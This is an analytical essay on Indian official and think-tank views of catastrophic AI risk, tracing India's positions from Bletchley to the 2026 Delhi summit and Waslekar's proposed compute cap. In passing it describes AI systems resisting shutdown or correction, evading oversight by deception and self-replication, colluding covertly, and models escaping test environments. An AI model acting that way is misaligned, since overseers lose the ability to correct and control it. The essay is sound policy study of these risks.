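# How India's strategic community views catastrophic and existential risk from AI

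## Who speaks on strategy in India, and what the catastrophic-risk claim says

India's strategic community is a loose group of officials, retired diplomats and officers, think-tank scholars, columnists and technologists who shape the country's debate on security and foreign policy. Since 2023 its members have had to respond to the claim, made mostly abroad, that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. A few American and Chinese companies build nearly all such models. India builds none but is a large market for them, and it has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, through which the great powers tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

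Indian reactions differ widely. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reported on 21 September 2026 that sources in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI, saw no reason for India to pause its AI research, since the country is not at the frontier. Ten days later the newspaper ran Ajay Kumar's column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), titled after Gandhi's word for non-violence. Kumar warned that humanity could face extinction "perhaps within this decade".

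The two positions are partly compatible. The ministry's sources were talking about India's own research, and they added that safety did concern them. Kumar agreed that India has no frontier capability, but he wanted it to write rules anyway and to press Washington and Beijing to accept common ones. A country with no frontier research to pause can still lose a great deal from AI built elsewhere. Many Indian speakers accept one part of the risk claim and reject another, so it helps to consider the parts separately.

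### The claim in three parts

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of American labs, called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as urgently as pandemics or nuclear war (The News International, *AI's dark side*, 2026). The argument regained force in September 2026. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

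Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and an AI model helps, doing what its user wants. Making a pathogen or a nerve agent has taken years of training and usually a team. A model that can plan the work and correct mistakes would let a smaller, less skilled group try, and the same applies to breaking into a power grid. In a report for the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) say that terrorists who once had to smuggle men and material into India could instead design a disease, and that the country's dense cities and thin rural health services would help it spread.

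People could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. Developers train a system by rewarding measured results, and it may learn to pursue something other than what they meant. Being switched off or corrected gets in the way of almost any goal, so a capable enough system has reason to avoid both. Proponents worry most about the point when AI does the work of improving AI. Kumar describes a feedback loop in which capability grows faster than researchers can understand or control it.

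The claim that AI could cause extinction takes further premises. The systems would have to prevail over every government and army, and humanity would have to get no second chance after its first serious mistake. The systems still wouldn't need to be malicious. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026) repeats the field's stock example of machines whose only goal is to make paper clips and that wipe out humans along the way. Another route involves existing weapons. In Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), a computer science professor quoted by the news agency AFP imagined an AI hacking early-warning systems and so persuading people to start a nuclear war. That is surely the least far-fetched of these scenarios for India, which has two nuclear-armed neighbours, although a regional nuclear war would be a catastrophe well short of extinction. People in this debate generally use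 "catastrophic risk" for mass casualties or the collapse of vital systems, and "existential risk" for extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

MK, a columnist for *The Pioneer*, treats AI-assisted cyberattacks and models that escape their test environments as present facts, but allows for scepticism about extinction. Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, reports an interviewee's objection that a long set of decisions lies between an AI system and anything happening in the real world. This objection has some force against extinction, but much less against misuse, where the people making the decisions want the harm. It also weakens as companies hand more of the decisions to software agents.

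Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, divide the subject in a similar way. Their table of thirteen AI risks has separate entries for loss of control, national security (which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. They recommend that India study loss of control in detail when it draws up its own classification of risks, but they place existential threats among the matters with no pressing need for regulation.

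The parts of the catastrophic-risk claim also call for different remedies. People worried about misuse will want to restrict who can use the most capable models, or at least their dangerous functions, while those worried about loss of control will want tests, outside inspectors and perhaps a limit on how fast developers advance. Restricting access most hurts countries with no frontier models of their own, so an Indian official can fully accept the warnings about bioweapons and still dislike that remedy.

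### Who is placed to influence what

MeitY matters most from day to day. It drafts the rules and also runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme of subsidised computing and home-grown models, so the ministry that would restrain AI also needs AI to spread in order to succeed. It has changed its position, and on 8 October 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the time had come to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper, as Business Today's *'Time has come'* (2026) reported. The paper was due within a month. It was still not out in December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

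Other parts of government do not always agree with MeitY. Mohanty and Sahu found that the ministry favoured light-touch regulation in 2024, but one official who helped frame AI policy told them it was "not doing enough" about the risks. They expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to be highly influential, because both work across agencies. The secretariat serves the National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, and is the natural body to handle questions about bioweapons and cyberattacks. Waslekar and colleagues want a unit within the council to monitor extreme AI threats. The Principal Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet on science, had the task of consulting the ministries and giving strategic guidance on regulation.

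The Ministry of External Affairs gets involved when AI is the subject of treaties or summit declarations. Its disarmament division handles both nuclear issues and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so some of the diplomats who deal with military AI probably gained their early experience in nonproliferation.

Two research institutes are close to government. The Ministry of Defence funds the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), where serving and retired officers work beside civilian scholars. The Research and Information System for Developing Countries (RIS) is the External Affairs ministry's institute for economic and development policy. Their scholars do not simply repeat the official line, but they are unlikely to break openly with a parent ministry, so their papers are perhaps better evidence of what officials find acceptable than of what independent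 scholars think. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* is typical in tone. It names misuse and loss of control as the two concerns behind the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and recommends voluntary mechanisms that suit India's strategic interests.

The other think tanks have looser ties, and some of the ties matter here:

- The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in Delhi began with money from the Reliance group and hosts the Raisina Dialogue, India's main foreign-policy conference, jointly with the External Affairs ministry. Reliance-backed Jio Platforms is also among the companies that won bids to supply chips to the IndiaAI Mission, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). This does not show that Reliance shapes what ORF publishes on AI, but the group does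 have a commercial stake in the question.
- Carnegie India, which published Mohanty and Sahu's paper, is the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. It has good access to the Western safety debate, and for the same reason its scholars are open to the charge of importing it.
- NatStrat has Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser, as its convenor. He wrote the foreword to the Strategic Foresight Group's report, and suggested there that the National Security Council Secretariat study what future AI means for sovereignty and security. An argument from that source has a fair chance of reaching the officials it concerns.
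- The Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru has no parent ministry. It trains people in public policy, and its analysts pick over the government's AI spending.

Technical centres have influence because ministries lack engineers. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras is the leading example. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads its AI school, chaired the committee that drafted the government's November 2025 AI guidelines.

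Founders and investors have the most direct commercial interest, and they influence policy. When companies that had installed chips for the mission asked to sell the capacity abroad, the government agreed. None of the industry representatives Mohanty and Sahu interviewed wanted a separate AI law. The founders disagree on strategy, though. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, has championed India as the world's capital of AI use cases, while Vivek Raghavan warns of "technological colonisation" (Business Today, *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns*, 2026). Raghavan co-founded Sarvam AI, which builds models and sells them as an alternative to foreign AI.

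### India's AI capacity in figures

India's AI mission has a five-year budget of Rs 10,372 crore, or roughly $1.2 billion. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev 2026) cites a Takshashila estimate that compute subsidies take more than 40 per cent of it. The mission has brought in more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, which Indian startups and researchers can rent for about Rs 65 an hour. The October 2026 bidding round was meant to add 10,000 more.

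Waslekar and colleagues compare India's 38,000 GPUs in late 2025 with 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China, counted in Nvidia H100-class chips. The comparison is rough because the Indian figure covers only the public programme and mixes H100s with other makes and models. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap with the United States.

India also uses surprisingly little of its GPU stock. A senior official told Business Standard in October that uptake of GPUs was too low, and Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published the same month, calls domestic capacity severely underutilised despite the subsidy. By July 2026 the government had allotted 9.3 million GPU-hours to approved projects, according to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026). At full use, 38,000 GPUs would supply that in about ten days. The total may leave out chips that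 the mission set aside for companies building large models, so the true figure could be much higher. Even so, a shortage of chips is unlikely to be the only thing holding India back.

The government has also picked 20 domestic model proposals for support, 12 large and eight small, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Sarvam's two have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, while Waslekar and colleagues describe leading models as having trillions. India ranks third in Stanford University's index of national AI "vibrancy", according to the same ANI report, but the index combines many indicators, and a country can do well on it without a frontier model.

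Indians depend on foreigners for the most capable systems. By June 2026 the risk in this was no longer hypothetical, because the United States had extended its controls from chips to frontier models. Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) also traced the dependence through computing hardware and software frameworks. Raghavan, the leading advocate of self-reliance, warned in November that foreign models could make India a digital colony (Business Standard, 2026). Yet even he finds it hard to do without them. His company had announced a service for running open-weight models, which anyone may download, and Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan point out in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* that Chinese developers had made several of them.

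### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many Indian strategists view rules about who may have a dangerous technology in light of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the category to the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection. In return, these members get a right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. India took part in the original negotiations but refused to sign. It first tested a device in 1974, after the cut-off, so it could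 join only by giving up nuclear weapons. Indian critics call the arrangement nuclear apartheid because it permanently divides the world into states allowed the weapon and states forbidden it. They also remember the decades of export controls and sanctions that denied India technology after the 1974 test. No comparable treaty exists for AI, but the Indian worry is that a future one might favour the countries already ahead and restrict the rest.

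### What the evidence can bear

Almost everything known about these views comes from official texts, speeches, newspaper columns, think-tank papers and interviews. Mohanty and Sahu's seventeen interviews were anonymous, so an official involved in AI policy could criticize MeitY without being named. But seventeen people who work on AI policy are not a representative sample of the strategic community, the questions were about regulation in general, and the answers predate the events of 2026. All these sources can show that a view exists and who holds it, but not how many others share it.

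Some gaps in the public record are predictable. Serving officials often speak as unnamed "sources", as MeitY's did in September, and retired people write more freely than serving ones. Secret assessments are unavailable, so the National Security Council Secretariat may take catastrophic risk far more seriously, or far less, than any public document suggests. Articles in Indian newspapers also don't always express Indian opinion. The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), for example, is an Associated Press report from Los Angeles.

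Published opinion also overrepresents people who write in English. The Hindi press covers the subject too, and does more than translate foreign warnings. Prabhasakshi's column *एआई से जुड़े महाविनाश के खतरे* ("The dangers of AI-linked mass destruction", 2026) based its argument on Anthropic's report that people in Houthi-controlled Yemen had tried to use its AI to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Three weeks later, Jagran's *'अगले 10 सालों में इंसान को खत्म कर सकता है AI'* reported a former Google DeepMind researcher's estimate of a 33 per cent chance that AI destroys human civilisation within ten years. Indians also argue about politics in Tamil, Bengali, Marathi and a dozen other languages, and an account based on Delhi's English-language papers and think tanks will miss most of that.

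## What the Indian government said and signed from Bletchley to the Delhi summit

On 1 November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, India endorsed for the first time the claim that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Together with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China, it affirmed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories distinguished misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention extinction.

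Parts of the text suited India. The signatories accepted that regulation should be "pro-innovation and proportionate", that each country might classify risks according to its own circumstances, and that developing countries needed help to build AI capacity. India could sign without committing to any particular domestic rule.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, represented India at Bletchley. IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, reported that he took part in a ministerial round table on the risks of frontier AI, but his published remarks were mostly about "safety & trust for users, and accountability for platforms" and the need to "mitigate user harm". User harm is an idea from the regulation of social media, where the victim is usually someone on the service. It fits fraud and abuse well but fits an engineered disease badly, because most of the victims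 would never have used the model that helped to design it.

Indian officials knew the other argument. IndiaAI's *Here are the key takeaways of the UK AI Safety Summit 2023* lists two types of risk, loss of control and misuse, and gives cyber and biological attacks as examples of misuse. According to the same article, Chandrasekhar described AI as a "kinetic enabler" of India's digital economy and said the government knew how to handle its potential downsides. He may have said more in the closed sessions.

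### Seoul: two texts, one Indian signature

India's name is missing from the Seoul Declaration, which came out of an online leaders' session on 21 May 2024, during the second summit. The guest list for that session was short. According to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024), the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, along with the heads of some international organisations. Even so, accounts of the summit often leave the impression that India stepped back. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, lists India among the "notable omissions" from the declaration.

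The signatories of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024) match that list: ten countries (including South Korea, the host) and the European Union. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the leaders' session convened the same governments as Bletchley, which is hard to reconcile with the signatures. India does not appear to have given a reason for its absence, and would have had no need to if it was not invited.

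Ministers met in person the following day, and India signed the resulting *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). It is more specific about catastrophic risk than anything India had signed before or later signed at Delhi. In it, ministers from 27 countries recognised two kinds of "severe risks". A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means copying and changing itself without permission.

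The ministers also planned to define thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe unless reduced, and wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model. China sent officials to Seoul but did not sign the ministerial statement, so for a time India had committed to more in writing than China had.

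The commitment required little of India, though. The statement is not a treaty, and the governments' main practical task was to promote outside testing of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", of which India had none.

### Paris and a safety institute

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi and French President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired the third summit in Paris in February 2025. The organisers had widened the subject to sustainability, human rights and inclusion, and Singh and colleagues describe a shift away from the first two summits' focus on existential threats. Close to sixty countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

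Britain and the United States gave nearly opposite reasons for not signing, which matters for what India did a year later. Britain objected that the text was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, wanted governments to talk about AI's opportunities and warned that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation. Within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments had helped make "AI safety" a diplomatic term, and both had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names by the time India began to prepare the next summit.

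India had meanwhile set up its own institute and kept "safety" in the name. The IndiaAI Safety Institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, under the government's heading "Safe and Trusted AI". Its fullest official description is in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. In its "hub-and-spoke" design, a central secretariat does research and drafting, and coordinates work by universities, companies and other parts of government. The drafting committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It would have no power to punish anyone, since enforcement stays with the regulators for each sector.

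The technical work already under way covered bias, privacy, explainable AI and machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The institute was also to forecast AI's effects, including those on jobs, competition, privacy, online safety and data handling. The list includes neither work on biological weapons nor testing of foreign frontier models before release. Britain had built its institute around such pre-release testing. The Indian mandate is broad enough to allow both, because the committee asked the institute to "test and evaluate AI systems for risks". The committee also asked the government to give the institute adequate resources, which suggests that it did not yet have them.

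### The Guidelines of November 2025

The Guidelines are the best evidence of what the government thought on its own account, since no foreign signature depended on them. They are advice to ministries, regulators and companies, and bind nobody. Ravindran's committee sorted the risks of AI into six categories:

1. malicious uses, such as deepfakes and attacks on AI models themselves
2. bias and discrimination
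3. failures of transparency
4. systemic risks, such as market concentration and geopolitical instability
5. loss of control, "which could disrupt public order and safety"
6. national security, with disinformation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons as the examples

The committee cited Mohanty and Sahu's 2024 paper for this classification, and Mohanty was himself a member. But the committee left out superintelligence and weapons of mass destruction, which the paper had listed. Eighteen months earlier, India had agreed in Seoul that AI might help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons.

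The committee gave loss of control its own subsection of about 160 words, where it said that AI systems "can evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict". It first recommended keeping a human in the loop who could review or override the system at critical decisions. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, it suggested circuit breakers and automatic limits. It also wanted monitoring, testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors. These controls are sensible for a trading system or a power grid, but they depend on an operator who can see what is going wrong and a system that doesn't resist being stopped. People who worry about loss of control doubt that those conditions will hold.

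In a section on foresight, the committee went further, writing that advanced systems "may create covert protocols or collaborate with each other" and so cause "disruptive loss of control". This was a fairly advanced worry for a government document in 2025. The resulting recommendation was also firmer than most of the others. The committee wanted India to "require" human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, particularly in critical infrastructure, though it preferred voluntary measures for risk in general.

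Ordinary harms still take up far more of the document. The committee mentioned deepfakes more than a dozen times and loss of control about five times. Its discussion of deepfakes includes most of two pages on how to label and trace AI-generated content. It called them "a growing menace" on which "immediate action is required", and proposed a group of experts to write global standards. It discussed bias in relation to fairness, the institute's research and the rules for several industries. It discussed fraud mainly as impersonation, which it thought existing criminal law could handle.

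An annex shows how the committee reached its best-known conclusion, that India did not yet need a separate AI law. It matches seven harms to the statutes that already cover them: sexual imagery of children, deepfake impersonation, misuse of personal data, misleading advertising, copyright infringement, market manipulation and hiring discrimination. The list is illustrative, and the argument is quite convincing for those seven harms. The committee did not include a model that helps to make a nerve agent, so the annex is little guide to whether Indian law could deal with one.

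The committee wanted India's risk framework to rest on "empirical evidence of harm", drawn from a national database of AI incidents, and it advised regulators to prioritise "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". This works well for deepfakes, because regulators can learn from each case, but an engineered pandemic would enter the database too late for regulators to prevent it. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

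The committee showed some awareness of this. "A threat to life" could include a biological attack, and the long-term plan provides for simulation exercises and for new laws as risks and capabilities emerge. In the introduction, the committee even mentioned that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in scientific research and other fields within a decade, and asked what that would mean for governance. That forecast came from a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, which also included questions about human extinction, but the committee did not report the answers to those.

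Its plans for who should handle national security are more limited than one might expect. A new AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy across the government. The suggested members include the home and external affairs ministries, but not the defence ministry or the National Security Council Secretariat. Security experts would sit on a separate committee that advises the group. The incident database could hold classified intelligence, and the police could work with the Safety Institute on risks to telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

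Government publicity then simplified all this. A December 2025 summary by the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, listed bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of AI's risks. Just before the Delhi summit, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) stated that the framework "prioritises innovation over restraint". The committee, however, had preferred "responsible innovation" to caution only where all other things were equal, which they are not in a case of catastrophic risk.

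### The Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit, which opened in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000 and investment announcements at more than $200 billion. India organised the programme around people, planet and progress, with seven working groups, one of them on "Safe and Trusted AI".

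The AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) is mainly about access to AI and its uses in development. Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in the main text from each summit and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in Delhi. The Bletchley figure is right if one counts both "safe", which appears three times, and "safety", which appears 12 times. The same method gives about 12 for the body of the Seoul Declaration, so the figure of 14 may be slightly high. The Delhi figure is also right, as the AI Impact Summit declaration does not contain "safe", "safety" or "risk".

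The series is a flawed measure of India's own position because it includes the Seoul Declaration, which India did not sign, and omits the ministerial statement, which it did. Comparing the wording is more revealing than comparing the totals. At Bletchley, governments agreed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The Delhi text refers instead to "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects", which "remains important". This seems to be a revision of the Bletchley sentence that removes the references to risk and urgency.

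The summit declaration lacked the word "safety" before the delegates arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, omits the word and is almost identical to the final version. The draft does not show who wanted the word left out.

The list of endorsers grew after the summit. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February. The version on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues, writing in April, list 92 countries plus the same two bodies. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration, which had not happened at any earlier summit.

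Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam, made two voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to test their models better in under-represented languages and cultures. Both would be useful to India, but neither deals with dangerous capabilities, the whole subject of the promises sixteen companies made in Seoul. The Seoul promises did not lapse, and according to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025. But India could have built on those promises as host and chose other subjects.

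India's other main document was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for wider access to basic AI resources, which Singh and colleagues say include computing power, datasets and open-source models. Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed the charter. The much larger group that backed the declaration only took note of it, so agreement on sharing AI was much narrower than support for the declaration.

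Safety remained on the agenda in the working group, whose members proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of methods for testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems, meant especially for countries in the Global South that cannot build their own. The declaration includes a "Trusted AI Commons" of benchmarks, tools and good practice, apparently the same project under another name. It could help a country with few specialists check a model before using it in a hospital or a welfare office. It could help detect a model's ability to design pathogens only if contributors supplied tests for that, and some of those tests are too sensitive to share openly.

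The American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the summit, but the United States still endorsed the declaration, which contained little to object to. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in its few pages, and the signatories mostly "take note" of initiatives or "recognize" them.

### Vaishnaw's foreword

In the same month Vaishnaw, the minister who had hosted the summit, put his name to a quite different document, the International AI Safety Report. The report began as a Bletchley project and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. India and other countries nominated experts to advise him. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability, with chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The organisers planned to present it at the Delhi summit.

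In his foreword, Vaishnaw called safety and security "critical priorities" as AI grows more capable. He picked out three practical approaches from the report for reducing "high-impact failures": model evaluations, "dangerous capability thresholds" and "'if-then' safety commitments". When the three are combined, a developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add specified safeguards or hold the model back. Something close to this had already happened in 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that kind of help to novices.

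Vaishnaw also linked safety to development, writing that for India and the Global South it was tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness". He asked for fair access to computing power and data, and for "responsible openness" of models. Openness can conflict with safety because a developer cannot take back a model's weights once anyone can download them, so a dangerous-capability threshold would sometimes mean less openness. "Responsible" is presumably meant to cover such cases, but he did not say what limits he would set.

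In his foreword, Vaishnaw described the report's proposals with approval but did not adopt them as Indian policy. He was still more specific than a courtesy foreword required. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, named no particular risk or safeguard in his foreword to the same report.

### Did India drop catastrophic risk, or trade the word away?

Read on their own, the Bletchley and Delhi declarations suggest that India dropped the subject of catastrophic risk. The Guidelines partly support this reading. Issued three months before the summit for domestic use, they already gave frontier dangers much less weight than deepfakes and bias. The promises India sought from the companies also support it, as does a remark by Singh and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the summit, that India stayed committed to discussing safety "despite not pushing for its inclusion in the summit declaration".

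The change between 2023 and 2026 was smaller than the word count suggests, because Indian officials had never organised policy around catastrophic risk. No Indian document from these years makes it a priority for domestic policy, and Chandrasekhar talked about user harm the day after India signed the Bletchley text. India did acknowledge the risk in Seoul, but doing so required little of the government. The ministerial statement, the passage on covert coordination between AI systems and Vaishnaw's foreword all show that officials accepted the risk existed.

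The other reading is that India gave up the vocabulary to get the big powers to sign. The best evidence for this is the government's own standard phrase, "safe and trusted AI", which appears in the subtitle of the Guidelines, in the IndiaAI Mission and in the name of the summit's working group. The matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". India had no reason of its own to avoid "safe", and London and Washington had come to prefer "secure", so the change probably came from negotiation.

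The trade cannot have been the same with all three powers, however. China had accepted "catastrophic" at Bletchley and would hardly have refused a text because it mentioned safety. Britain had complained that the Paris statement did too little on national security, and the Delhi declaration has only a few words on security of any kind. That leaves the United States, which had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute and was the government most hostile to international rules. If India left out "safety" to gain a signature, the signature was most likely American. Even then, the constant repetition of "voluntary" may have mattered more to Washington than the omission of "safety".

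If there was a trade, India did well from it, because the word "safe" had mattered little in its own policy. Other countries may have lost more. The Delhi text does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to settle before Paris, and a summit that both the United States and China endorsed would have been a natural place to revive them. The Brussels draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version exists. If that version had "safe" in the heading, the evidence for a trade would be much stronger.

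## The view that catastrophic AI risk is a real concern for India

Some Indian writers want the government to do far more about catastrophic risk than sign declarations. They think AI could kill very large numbers of Indians or escape human control altogether, and that India should act on this even though it has no frontier laboratory to regulate. The fullest early statement of the case was *India's AI Gambit*, an essay by Sundeep Waslekar that NatStrat and the business publication Founding Fuel ran in mid-2025. Waslekar heads the Strategic Foresight Group and has a background in conflict mediation and talks on reducing nuclear risk.

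### Waslekar's inverse NPT

Waslekar starts from the view, shared by Indian officials, companies and scientists, that AI should serve development. India has been building cloud infrastructure and language models to depend less on others. It also has a safety institute, which he associates with deepfakes, explicit content and financial fraud. But the leading powers hope for systems that produce new scientific theories and chemical compounds, and some of their companies are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that surpasses human intelligence. When he wrote, some scientists thought it could be three years away. He complained that Indian policymakers and technology leaders had "largely sidestepped the AGI debate", a caution he found understandable but possibly shortsighted.

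He gave two reasons for concern. The race will change markets and military power everywhere, so India can't avoid the effects by ignoring it. The United States and China are also quietly negotiating rules while they compete, and India will have to accept those rules if it takes no part. Neither reason depends on AGI arriving soon. Waslekar and colleagues later quoted a business leader who told an online discussion in July 2025 that India should prepare even if the chance of AGI by 2030 was only 10 per cent.

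The technical examples are the weakest part of the essay. AutoML-Zero, which Waslekar presents as a system that lets AI modify its own architecture, was a 2020 Google research project in which a search program assembled simple learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. He also cites an AI that generated 40,000 toxic compounds in six hours, including the nerve agent VX, as evidence that AI can deceive, manipulate and cause harm. That experiment was real and alarming, but the researchers had deliberately set the program to look for toxic molecules, and they didn't make any of them. It is good evidence that AI can be misused, but it doesn't show that people could lose control of it. The models that escaped their test environments in 2026 would have been a much better example.

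His remedy is an "AI of Humanity Agreement", which India would propose with the rest of the Global South. It would cap the computing power anyone may use at 10²⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual calculations) for training a model and 10²¹ for inference, which means running the trained model. Waslekar doesn't say whether the inference limit applies to one answer, one customer or a whole data centre. He set the cap well above what he expected GPT-5 to need and at 100,000 times what Indian language models used. It would last ten years at first, with reviews every five.

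The agreement would also create a Global AI Accelerator, an international laboratory for research on health, climate and other sciences, along the lines of the ITER fusion project. Three regional centres, in India, Brazil and South Africa, would train people from across the Global South.

Waslekar calls the scheme an inverse NPT. The NPT favours the countries that already had the weapon, whereas the cap would restrain only the few leading companies, mostly American and Chinese, and leave everyone else free to catch up. The cap would not hold India back, since India will run short of money, electricity, chips and trained people long before it reaches 10²⁸ FLOP. The proposal is politically clever because it puts the burden on the countries already ahead, while Indians who take the extinction argument seriously often have to accept remedies that favour those countries.

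Waslekar's treaty would depend on the United States and China agreeing to restrain their own companies, whereas the nuclear powers joined a treaty that exempted them. He thought both governments might be receptive because neither wants to give a few corporations too much control. That looked optimistic even then, and in February 2026 the American delegation in Delhi rejected global governance of AI.

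A cap on computing also does not cover some of the dangers. The program that produced the structure of VX, the essay's most frightening example, needed only a tiny fraction of 10²⁸ FLOP, so the agreement would have allowed it.

### A job for the National Security Council

In January 2026, Waslekar and two colleagues published a longer report, which turned to what the Indian state could do by itself. Its summary recommendations do not include the compute cap. They want the government to sort AI systems into three classes of risk. The "totally unacceptable" class includes systems that can help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and systems capable of deception, self-replication or behaviour beyond human control. Deepfakes and fraud are in the lowest class, although they get much more attention than loss of control in the government's Guidelines.

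Every AI system, Indian or imported, would need a report on what it means for national security. The National Security Council would run exercises on AI-enabled bioweapons, cyberattacks and escalation by autonomous systems. Officials would have standard procedures for responding to attempts to build a weapon with AI.

Waslekar put the proposals more bluntly when Alok Joshi, chairman of the government's National Security Advisory Board, launched the report in Delhi on 15 January. According to *India's AI Gambit* (2026), Strategic Foresight Group's account of the event, Waslekar called on the council to meet urgently and consider controls on importing the most dangerous models, a mandatory "national security assessment card" for every model, and a mechanism to follow threats from AI "hour-by-hour".

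Monitoring is the easiest of these to defend. It would take a modest team of analysts and would not commit India to anything. A government that learns early about a dangerous new capability also has more time to warn its hospitals and power companies.

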